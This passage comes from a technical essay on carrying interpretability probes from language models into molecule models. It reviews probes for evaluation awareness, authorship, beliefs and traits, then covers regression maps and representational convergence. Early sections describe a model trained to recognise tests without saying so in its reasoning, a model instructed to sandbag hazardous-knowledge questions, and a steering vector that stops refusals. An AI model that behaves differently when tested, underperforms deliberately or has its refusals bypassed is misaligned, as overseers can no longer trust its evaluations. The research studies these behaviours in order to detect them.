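Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They fitted a logistic probe on prompts labelled as testing or deployment and applied it to rewritten versions of held-out prompts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even where the rewriting cut one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8% when it had to say in words whether a prompt was testing or deployment. However, the rewrites preserved the prompts' meaning, so the AUROC would also have stayed high for a probe that followed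 their subject matter. Across the models studied, the strength of the probe signal did not correlate significantly with how well a model could tell tests from ordinary use when asked.

All of these studies label prompts by their source or framing, which does not show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, came closer to labelling recognition itself. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. They then used the sign to label each prompt and tested how well ten probes, fitted on the original model, could predict it from activations recorded before it appeared.

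The most successful probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets at the best position, just before the model starts its reasoning. Four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, about the level of guessing. Donnelly and colleagues took one of these four from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety. One of the four reached 0.931 on a single dataset, but every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

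The six other probes were trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned evaluation. The best, which scored 0.661, was a mean difference, and the worst, which scored 0.477, was a logistic classifier. Their labels also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about which fitting method is better in general.

The test may be harsher than it looks, because the extra training could have changed the representations the probes relied on. The sign is also an imperfect label. When a system prompt told the model that it belonged to the family that uses the sign, it used the sign in nearly all answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used in safety tests. The sign therefore depends more on whether a prompt looks like an exam question than on the intentions behind it. Still, the probes could not predict this fairly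 conspicuous behaviour in a close relative of the model they came from, so they are poor candidates for transfer to a molecule model.

### Probes for authorship and character

Another kind of self-knowledge is recognising one's own writing. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed Llama3-8b-Instruct single texts and asked whether it had written them. The model distinguished its own texts from human ones in three of four collections, with accuracies of 57% to 66%. The base version, which had not been trained as a chatbot, performed at chance on all four.

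In a related task, Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model two texts side by side and found that it used length to identify its own, which were often longer. When they cut all texts to the same length, the model could still mostly distinguish its texts from human ones but had great difficulty distinguishing them from those of other chatbots. They suggest that chatbots acquire a similar style from similar training. If so, "I wrote this" and "a chatbot wrote this" are nearly the same judgement, and a probe fitted on human and machine texts cannot separate them.

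The researchers computed the direction by averaging the differences over 290 pairs in which the model had judged both texts correctly. They then removed the part that overlapped with producing answers such as "Yes" and "A" or pronouns such as "I" and "she". Even after this, the words most associated with the positive end included "my" and "I", and those most associated with the negative end included "their" and "other". This result fits either a concept of self or a direction for first-person speech.

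*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses "self-recognition" in a different sense, for a method that works like watermarking. The method adds a random vector to a model's activations while the model writes, then detects the vector's influence in the activations when the model processes the finished text. This identifies the source of the text without requiring the model to have a concept of itself.

Other probes target character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers build "persona vectors" from a plain-language description of a trait. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activations with and without the trait. One set has a vector for each end of each of the five dimensions of a standard personality test. Such vectors can help monitor a chatbot. But a trait belongs to a character, and a novelist can describe an anxious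 or agreeable person without being one, so the vector is not evidence that the system represents itself as a trained program with that trait.

*From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) reports probes for a range of concepts related to self-consciousness in four language models. The patterns for the same concept were similar across the models. Shared self-concepts could explain this similarity, but so could the use of the same sentences for all four models.

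### Checks that separate a concept from its companions

The oldest of the usual checks is the control task, from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. It addresses the worry that a probe learns the answers by itself and would do so whatever the model represented. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates it with parts of speech. A probe could reach high accuracy by memorising that "walk" is a verb, without using any grammar. In the control task, researchers assign every word a random part of speech, keep that assignment throughout the text, and fit the probe again. The difference is called selectivity:

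selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

For a concept that belongs to a whole text, the simplest control shuffles the labels among the texts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that probes with shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a yes-or-no task, while the real probes reached almost 100%.

Selectivity has limits as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels also fell when researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so this accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is an odd comparison for a real language task because its ideal solution is pure memorisation.

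A more serious limit for audits is that selectivity cannot distinguish a concept from the topic words that go with it, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to both. A probe for age that responds only to "homework" and "pension" will do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, so it will pass the selectivity test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question.

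To control for a property known to accompany the concept, researchers can shuffle labels only among examples that share that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will reach the right answer from a given point in its reasoning. Success is more likely at some points than at others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes with the real labels still outscored those with shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, a difference that position cannot explain. Auditors could likewise shuffle users' ages only among conversations about the same topic.

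Companions that nobody has thought of require other methods. One is Garg's comparison of a probe with a classifier that receives only the text, which is most informative when both are tested on a domain they were not trained on. Garg applied it to published probes for whether a statement is true. On statements that one number is larger than another, the text classifier reached 99%, so a high probe score there means little. Researchers had also trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish. The text classifier fell to 49% on this transfer while the probes reached 97%, so what the probes had learned was not in the surface wording.

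Testing a probe on a different kind of statement from those it was trained on can also expose a bad probe. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was right 7% of the time on "smaller than" statements. It had evidently learned a pattern that is reversed in "smaller than" statements.

For a self probe, the new texts should be ones for which the possible explanations predict different responses. A person's diary uses the first person but involves no AI. A school exam has the style of a test, and a chatbot's reply to a cooking question has the assistant's character. A news report on safety testing describes an AI under test but has none of these features. A probe that detects passages about an AI under test should respond only to the news report, while a probe that detects whether the model itself is under test should respond to none of the four,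 provided the model is not being tested on them.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the activations, as Karvonen did with player skill in chess. Zhu and colleagues did this with questions about characters who had missed a change. Mistral-7B answered 33% of them correctly, with or without a random direction added. Adding a direction for "the character believes it, but it is false" raised accuracy to 66%, but lowered accuracy on characters who had seen the change from 95% to 85%. On harder questions, which required working back from an action to a belief, the intervention raised accuracy for false beliefs from 22% to 44% but lowered it for true beliefs from 91% to 61%. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push towards the opposite answer.

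To test the user probes, Chen and colleagues shifted one user attribute at a time inside the model and asked GPT-4 to match the resulting answers to the attributes. GPT-4 matched them correctly for at least 80% of the 30 questions for each attribute. The directions that read an attribute best were not the ones that changed the answers most. In one example, LLaMa2Chat offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after a shift towards low socioeconomic status. These changes are better evidence than the probes' accuracy that the model represents the user, because the text of the question stayed the same.

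Results for test awareness are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, and adding the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. A sentence about deployment in the prompt recovered 83%. Nayan and colleagues had more success intervening at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once. Their direction shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and random directions had no such effect. But the model became safer when they pushed it towards "deployment" and less safe when they pushed it towards "evaluation", the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only when tested.

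Interventions also need a test of specificity. Ackerman and Panickssery could use their authorship direction to make the model claim or deny having written practically any text. To check that the direction did not simply make the model say yes, they applied it to an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names. At the layer where the direction worked best, pushing towards "self" had no effect on that task, and pushing the other way had a modest effect.

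Removing a direction is less conclusive than adding one. As *Refit the Probe* argues, removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because a new probe may find the same concept elsewhere in the activations.

### When a probe is ready to leave its source model

Before auditors carry a probe into a scientific model, it should meet four conditions in the language model, with the layer, token and threshold fixed in advance:

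1. On texts from a new source and in a new format, it clearly outperforms a classifier that receives only the words.
2. With shuffled labels, including shuffles within a topic or format, its performance falls to chance.
3. It gives the right answer on texts chosen to set the concept against topic words, first-person wording, the assistant's character and the style of test questions.
4. Adding its direction changes the relevant behaviour more than random directions do, and has little effect on unrelated tasks.

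The belief probes of Zhu and colleagues come closest to what an audit needs. Their labels can't be predicted from any single word, and random directions did not reproduce their effect. A character who misses a swap is also a simple case of a person overlooking something, which is what an audit looks for. The probes' main weakness is that the stories all follow the same few templates. Auditors could test them on case reports or correspondence, where people's mistaken beliefs take less predictable forms.

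The self probes are further from ready than the probes for people. The test-awareness probes have trouble with the third condition, and the authorship direction may represent chatbot style or first-person speech rather than authorship. Building the probes from better text could solve these problems in a language model, but a molecular model may have nothing that corresponds to "self".

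## How a probe is carried from one model to another

Auditors can't apply a text-derived probe directly to a molecule model, because it usually has a different number of activations per layer from the language model. Even if the numbers matched, the 300th activation of one model would have no particular connection to the 300th of the other. Auditors instead use the alignment map to predict the language model's activations from the molecule model's, then apply the probe to the predictions.

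### Fitting the map and moving the probe

Suppose the auditors have run a set of shared inputs, such as molecules in SMILES, through both models. For input i, let sᵢ be the list of activations in the source model and tᵢ the list in the target model. The auditors look for a matrix M and a list of constants c such that

s ≈ Mt + c

M is a table of weights with one row for each source activation. Each row holds the weights that predict this activation from all the target activations. If the source layer has 4,000 activations and the target layer 800, M has 3.2 million entries, and a modest number of shared inputs cannot determine them reliably. Auditors can therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It chooses M and c to minimise

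Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − Mtᵢ − c‖² + α‖M‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first part is the prediction error, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between language models in this way, and chose α by testing the maps on texts they had left out of the fitting.

The source probe gives the score w·s + b. Replacing s with its prediction gives

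w·(Mt + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·t + (w·c + b)

The transferred probe therefore has the weights Mᵀw and the constant w·c + b, where Mᵀ, the transpose of M, is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The constant shifts every score by the same amount, so it does not affect the AUROC.

The auditors also have to decide which activations to pair. Language models from different developers often split the same string into different tokens, so their tokens do not correspond one to one. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by using only the activations at the last token of each text, which gives one pair per text. They took these activations from one layer in each model, a little under halfway through.

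### Why steering vectors need the opposite map

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, as Karvonen did to make a chess model play better or worse. To carry one into another model, they need a map from source to target, t ≈ Ns + d. If they add δ to the source activations, the predicted change in the target is

N(s + δ) + d − (Ns + d) = Nδ

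The constants cancel, and the carried vector is Nδ. Researchers fit N separately, by regressing target activations on source activations. N is not the inverse of M, since a matrix with different numbers of rows and columns has no inverse.

The two rules differ because a probe takes activations as its input, while a steering vector is a change in activations. Suppose each model has two activations, s₁ and s₂ in the source and t₁ and t₂ in the target, with t₁ = 10s₁ and t₂ = s₂. A source probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1) in the target, because 0.1t₁ + t₂ equals s₁ + s₂. Adding 1 to s₁ corresponds to adding 10 to t₁, so a steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), which points in a very different direction from the converted probe.

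*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses both rules to carry whole sparse autoencoders between models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into many separate features. One half detects the features, like a set of probes, and the other half adds them back together, like a set of steering vectors. The paper's formula carries the two halves with maps that run in opposite directions.

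Using the wrong rule can ruin a probe. When Sadeghi and Becker used the probe rule to carry truthfulness and sentiment probes into Gemma-3-12B, the probes kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative figure means worse than guessing. The damage was smaller for the other two models in the study. An auditor who made this mistake with a molecule model might conclude that it contains no human concepts.

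### The transferred probe as a regression on scores

The auditors could also find the transferred probe without the map. They would record the source probe's score for every shared input, then fit a ridge regression with the same α to predict these scores from the target's activations. This produces exactly the same probe.

To prove this, subtract the average from every activation in both models, which takes care of the constants. Let S be the matrix of source activations, with one row per shared input, and T the corresponding matrix for the target. The solution of the ridge regression is

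Mᵀ = (TᵀT + αI)⁻¹TᵀS

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ⁻¹ denotes the inverse. Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights w gives

Mᵀw = (TᵀT + αI)⁻¹Tᵀ(Sw)

Sw is the list of the source probe's scores on the shared inputs, with their average subtracted. The right-hand side is the standard ridge formula for predicting those scores from the target's activations, which completes the proof. M consists of a separate regression for each source activation, and the weighted sum of these regressions is the regression that predicts the weighted sum of the source activations.

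A small example with invented activations shows the two routes. The source probe has weights 1 and −1, and α is 0.

| Molecule | Target activations | Source activations | Source probe's score | Transferred probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| D | (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) | 0 | −1 |

The regression for the first source activation gives 2t₁ + t₂, and the regression for the second gives t₁ + t₂. The probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves t₁, so the transferred weights are (1, 0). Regressing the four scores 2, 0, −2 and 0 directly on the target activations also gives (1, 0).

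The map adds no information about the concept beyond the source probe's scores on the shared inputs. The language model may have been trained on millions of pages about what people believe, but it contributes only one number per molecule to the transferred probe. If another probe, or a person working by hand, gave each molecule the same score as the source probe did, the transferred probe would be identical. A belief probe's scores for molecules may also have nothing to do with belief, and a better map can't fix that.

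The map is still convenient, because auditors can fit it once and use it for many probes. But its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well any one probe will transfer. Researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in activations that the map predicts. A probe relies on one combination of activations, and a map with an R² of 0.2 could predict that combination better than a map with an R² of 0.7. Auditors should therefore also report how well the target's activations predict the probe's scores on shared inputs not used in the fitting.

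The formula also implies that ridge regression gives no weight to a direction in the target's activations that does not vary across the shared inputs. If the target model represents something about people only for unusual molecules, and the shared inputs contain none of these, the transferred probe will not detect it. The shared inputs should therefore be at least as varied as the data on which the auditors want to test the model.

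The identity is exact only if the map is linear and is fitted with the same penalty for every source activation and no penalty on the constants. Chen and colleagues trained their two maps together, with an extra penalty if one map did not undo the other, so the identity holds only approximately for their probes.

### Transfers between language models

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most informative test of probe transfer. They carried probes in both directions between each pair of three models from different developers (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it). The truthfulness probes separated true from false answers to questions that often attract misconceptions, and the sentiment probes separated positive from negative Yelp reviews. All the probes were mean differences, adjusted to give less weight to directions with a lot of variation within each group.

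The maps between models were fitted on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences and the first half of each, 12,800 texts in all, with no labels for truth or sentiment. Each model's own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin above chance (0.5), giving AUROCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.94.

These percentages are somewhat flattering, because an AUROC near 1 has little room to show differences. Sadeghi and Becker therefore converted the results to d′, which is the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

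d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On this scale, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation. A probe that loses a third of its d′ can still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC.

The maps were fairly inaccurate. Their R² was between 0.48 and 0.70 on new Wikipedia text, but only 0.13 to 0.26 on the truthfulness texts and 0.23 to 0.47 on the reviews. The identity explains how a probe can still work after such a map, since only its own scores have to be predictable. It also shows that each transferred probe was in effect a regression on the source probe's scores for Wikipedia sentences, so the experiment relied on those sentences. They had no labels, but they were ordinary English about many subjects, so the truthfulness probe's scores could vary among them for reasons connected with truth. We can be much less sure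 of that with a collection of molecules.

Steering vectors transferred less well than probes. Sadeghi and Becker carried the plain mean difference for each concept to the target model and compared its effect with that of the target's own mean difference. The carried vector had 44% to 93% of the effect. This was a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons, or in 9 of 12 on the d′ scale. The 12 comparisons are far from independent because they come from only three models and two concepts, and nine were inconclusive under the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

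How well a probe transfers also depends on how it was built in the source model. Gemma's plain mean difference was a poor probe even in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.58 when the probe rule was used to carry it into the other two models. Several of the probes for test awareness and authorship described earlier are also plain mean differences. Auditors who want to transfer one should first compare it with an adjusted or logistic version in the source model.

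Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that a more flexible map can do better than a simple linear one. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of one model by taking a weighted mixture of all the layers of the other, with weights that depend on the input, and passing it through a small nonlinear network. They trained it on about a thousand conversations and tested it on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters.

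The test of probe transfer used linear probes for hallucination (false answers that the model presents as fact), fitted on a set of trivia questions. The activations of a second model, the one being audited, were then mapped into the activation space of the model that had the probe. The average AUROC was 0.683 when the two models were of similar size, 0.693 when the audited model was smaller, and 0.658 when it was larger. Command-V, an earlier method that fits a linear regression between single layers at matching depths, scored 0.589 to 0.605 on the same task.

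Mixing layers accounts for less than half of that improvement. When Sudakov and colleagues kept the rest of their method but paired each layer with just one other by depth, the AUROC was still 0.646 to 0.664. The scores also can't be compared with Sadeghi and Becker's, because hallucination may be harder to detect even with a model's own probe.

The flexibility of a nonlinear map makes an audit's results harder to interpret. If such a map leads to a high score, it may have helped extract the concept from the target's activations, in which case the score is weaker evidence that the target model represents the concept in a simple form. The regression identity also does not hold for a nonlinear map, so it is harder to say what the transferred probe has learned.

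Models from the same family are an easier case. Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, two small language models trained on the same data. On average over eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes fitted directly on the larger model. The researchers also transferred steering vectors meant to make Gemma-2 answer in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages.

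In a further experiment, the researchers examined which sparse autoencoder features transferred well between two sizes of GPT-2. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. A concept such as "what somebody believes" depends on meaning, so a good average result for a map would not show that the map had carried it.

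Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for why linear maps work at all. If two models learn from the same data, they may pick up the same underlying features, and each model's activations may be a different projection of one shared, larger space. A linear map could then convert one projection into the other. They tested this with steering vectors, not probes, between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. A vector that stops a model refusing harmful requests had about the same effect after transfer as one built directly in the receiving model, though they averaged over only 15 responses at each strength. (Their formula for the carried vector also adds the map's constant, which cancels in the derivation above.)

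The hypothesis covers only models that share their training data and their tokeniser, the method of splitting text into tokens. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that linear transfer also works across model families, but all their models learned from large amounts of ordinary text. A language model and MolFormer have different tokenisers and share little training data, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect a good map between them.

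### From text to image models, with CLIP as a bridge

Researchers have also carried concepts from text into models that never processed text. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) did this for image models trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of these models learned from the labels and others from the pictures alone.

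The method depends on CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. CLIP has one part that processes images and another that processes text. Training brings the output for an image close to the output for its caption, so the two kinds of output are directly comparable.

Moayeri and colleagues ran the ImageNet photographs through an ordinary image model and CLIP, and fitted a linear map from the image model's activations to CLIP's. To look for a concept such as "red food", they put the phrase into sentences such as "a photo of red food", ran these through CLIP's text encoder, and averaged the outputs. They then measured how closely the direction of a picture's mapped activations matched the direction of this average. This is a transferred probe whose weights come from a phrase instead of labelled examples, except that the score is divided by the length of the mapped activations.

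The results were good for concepts that are common in photographs. In a task with 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, image models trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing. For 28 visual attributes in another set of pictures, an ImageNet model had an AUROC of 0.8. On colours, most of the image models did better than CLIP itself.

That last result is consistent with the identity. Although the transferred probe is fitted only to CLIP's scores, the regression can average out errors in them. If the image model represents colour more clearly than CLIP does, the transferred probe can be more accurate than the scores used to fit it. The same could happen in an audit, as long as the source probe's scores on the shared inputs are right on average.

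The method failed on digits, where most of the image models scored only slightly above chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent the differences between digits, which are of little use for ImageNet. However, CLIP also did poorly on digits, and the photographs used to fit the map probably contained few clear examples of them. A poor source concept or a poor map could therefore have produced the same result. Fitting a probe directly on labelled digits would help separate these explanations.

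Moayeri and colleagues also tried mapping the text output into the image model's space, but this worked less well. They suspected the reason was CLIP's smaller number of activations. The two rules suggest another possible reason. Moving the text output forward treats it as a steering vector, although the task is to read a concept from activations.

Later work still uses the method but interprets a match more cautiously. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, point out that the method describes what is visible in a picture, which may have nothing to do with the model's decision. In their example, an image model classifies a picture as a cat and the method returns "cushions". In the terms introduced earlier, the method finds a readable variable. To look for a used one instead, they find the parts of the model that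 contribute most to the decision, generate an image that strongly activates those parts, and send this image through the map. For the same cat picture, this returns "whisker spots".

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, test more directly whether a model uses a concept. They fit linear maps in both directions between CLIP and two older image classifiers, remove chosen concepts from a picture's representation, and check whether the classification changes. CLIP's outputs for text and for images are known to lie in separate regions even when they match, so the researchers subtract the average from each kind of output to reduce the gap. An audit that builds probes from English passages and fits its map on SMILES strings could have a similar problem, since a language model's activations for prose and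 for chemical notation may also lie far apart.

The success of text-to-concept depends heavily on CLIP's training. CLIP can give a photograph a meaningful score for "red food" because it was trained on many captioned pictures. The linear map only allows that score to be reproduced from the image model's activations. A language model has seen some SMILES strings alongside English, but nothing in its training specifically brings a molecule's activations close to those of its description. A model trained on molecules paired with descriptions could work better than a language model, but it could carry over a concept about people only if those descriptions connected molecules with what people believed or wanted.

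### From language models to scientific models

None of these studies carried a probe from a language model into a scientific model that had never processed text, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much of its performance a probe would keep in MolFormer. The transfers between language models used ordinary text as the shared inputs, and the transfers into image models used photographs that CLIP could already relate to words. In both cases, researchers also had labelled examples for checking the result in the target model.

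A sensible first experiment would use a chemical concept, because software can then label the molecules. Researchers could build a probe for phenols in a language model from English passages, carry it into MolFormer through a map fitted on unlabelled molecules, and compare its AUROC with that of a phenol probe fitted directly on MolFormer. English passages suit this experiment because an audit for human concepts would also start from English. Using SMILES strings instead would make the test easier, because the source examples and the shared inputs would be of the same kind.

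If the phenol probe failed, a flat response from a belief probe would be almost no evidence about whether the model had learned about people. Success would show that a concept can be carried from English into a molecule model, at least if chemists write about the concept and a molecule's structure determines whether it applies. Success depends partly on how similarly the two models represent molecules, which researchers can also measure without fitting a map.

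## How far language models and scientific models represent things alike

A linear map between a language model and a molecule model is more likely to work if the two models already arrange molecules in similar ways. Researchers have compared these arrangements across dozens of models and found considerable agreement on small molecules. But their measures average over everything a model represents, so they cannot show that two models share a particular concept.

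### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (types of data, such as text and images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave; photographs and captions are like shadows of the same events, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the regularities of those events.

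Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect the representations of different models to converge. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for just a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. The first reason hardly applies to a model that only processes molecules, and Huh and colleagues mention a protein structure predictor as the kind of specialised system that might not converge.

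They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time, and gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences, so an image model and a text model arrive at the same similarities.

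The proof fails when one type of data leaves something out. Huh and colleagues then expect agreement only up to a limit that depends on the information both inputs contain and on each model's capacity. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture. SMILES strings have the same limitation, since they contain information about chemists only where the chemists' choices show in a molecule's structure. The hypothesis therefore predicts that language models and molecule models will come to agree on chemistry, but it gives no reason to expect agreement on what people believe or want, beyond the traces these leave in molecules.

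Even between text and image models, the measured agreement was modest. The best pair scored 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### Measuring alignment by nearest neighbours

To compare how two models represent things, researchers run the same items through both and list each item's neighbours, the k items that each model represents as most similar to it. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both models' lists, averaged over all items. This works even if the models have different numbers of activations, and it requires no map from one model's activations to the other's.

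Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) is a refinement that gives more weight to strong similarities. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of items i and j in one model, after subtracting the average similarity, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the other model. Then

Align(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

where the sum includes only pairs in which j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models. Dividing by the value for perfect agreement gives

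CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) × Align(L, L))

The table shows an example with k = 1 and invented similarities in parentheses.

| Molecule | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phenol | 4-methylphenol (4) | 4-methylphenol (3) |
| 4-Methylphenol | phenol (4) | phenol (3) |
| Cyclohexanol | cyclohexane (2) | phenol (2) |
| Cyclohexane | cyclohexanol (2) | cyclohexanol (1) |

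The models agree on three of the four neighbours, so the plain overlap is 0.75. For CKNNA, the products of the similarities for the shared pairs add up to 4×3 + 4×3 + 2×1 = 26. The squared similarities add up to 40 for model 1 and 23 for model 2, so CKNNA is 26/√(40 × 23), or about 0.86. It is higher than the plain overlap because the models disagree only about cyclohexanol, where the similarities are weak.

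A high score does not show that the models share any given concept. Suppose one of a language model's activations tracks whether a passage is about somebody's beliefs. That activation may be nearly the same for every SMILES string, so that it has almost no effect on which molecules are neighbours. The score could then be close to 1 whether or not the molecule model represents beliefs.

A good map can also exist when the score is low. For example, three molecules might have source activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second is nearest to the first. If the first of the two values is ten times as large in the target model, the second molecule moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes nearest to the first. A linear map still converts one model's activations into the other's exactly.

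*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more general philosophical objection, that measures based on covariation cannot determine what a representation is about when several things trigger it (the "disjunction problem"). If a laboratory made most of the fluorine-rich molecules in a collection, an internal variable that rises for them could represent fluorine, the laboratory, or "one or the other". Even perfect agreement between two models on these molecules would not show which of these the variable represents.

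### A comparison of 59 models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison that includes scientific models. Its list has 59 entries, including a random baseline and three general language models with three prompts each. Most of the others, called 3D models below, predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms in three dimensions. The list also includes protein models and a few chemistry models that process molecules as strings, including MolFormer.

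The inputs came from five datasets:

- QM9, about 134,000 small organic molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen
- OMol25, over 100 million molecular structures, many of them much larger and more varied
- OMat24, over 118 million inorganic materials, including unstable arrangements of atoms
- sAlex, a varied selection of inorganic materials in stable arrangements
- RCSB, the public archive of measured protein structures

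For each of the first four, Edamadaka and colleagues sampled 50,000 structures and recorded the activations at each model's last hidden layer.

They used four measures. CKNNA compares each structure's 25 nearest neighbours in two models, and distance correlation compares the distances between all pairs of structures. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent numbers are needed to describe a model's activations on a dataset. Information imbalance takes each structure's nearest neighbour in model A and finds its rank among the structure's neighbours in model B. The average rank, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of structures, is near 0 if A's neighbours predict B's and near 1 if they are no better than random. They calculated it in both directions because one model may contain information that the other lacks.

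The most important result for the audit comes from QM9, where Edamadaka and colleagues gave language models molecules as SMILES strings. The language models' activations aligned strongly with those of the string-based chemistry models, and aligned with those of the 3D models about as well as the string-based chemistry models' activations did. Alignment between string models and 3D models was lower than within either type, but higher than the best scores Huh and colleagues had found between language and vision models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that QM9 molecules are close to their most stable shapes, so a molecule's bonds largely determine where its atoms are.

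Some of the agreement between string models may arise because they respond to the spelling or length of the SMILES. Karnysheva and colleagues could detect rings even in untrained networks, probably from spelling. The list contains no untrained string model to show how much agreement spelling and length would produce. Spelling is a less likely explanation for the match with the 3D models, which receive no strings, though size and the mix of elements could still contribute. The intrinsic dimension on QM9 was only about 5 for the scientific models (and much higher for the language models), which suggests that a few broad properties account for most of the variation.

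On OMat24, models with smaller errors in predicted energy also had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. A similar trend appeared on QM9 with distance correlation. MACE-OFF was an exception, since it predicted energies well but aligned weakly with the other accurate models. This analysis covers only models that predict energies, so it is not evidence that a better language model will align more closely with a molecule model.

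Most of the 3D models were trained on inorganic materials, so the large molecules of OMol25 were new to them. Nearly all predicted the energies of these molecules poorly, yet their activations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a low-information representation that leaves out features needed for complex molecules. Models with the same training data resembled each other most on familiar materials, but on OMol25 similarity depended more on architecture.

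Two models can represent inputs alike because both have lost the same information. Before auditors treat high alignment on unfamiliar molecules as a sign that a map between the models will transfer concepts well, they should check that the target model performs well on those molecules.

The study is good evidence that language models and chemistry models represent some chemistry in similar ways, at least for small molecules. It supports the view that the phenol experiment proposed earlier is a realistic first test. It does not test anything about people, because none of the comparisons used information about who made a structure or why. The language models presumably represent a great deal about chemists, but the study would have given much the same result if they did not.

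### Critics of the convergence hypothesis, and replies

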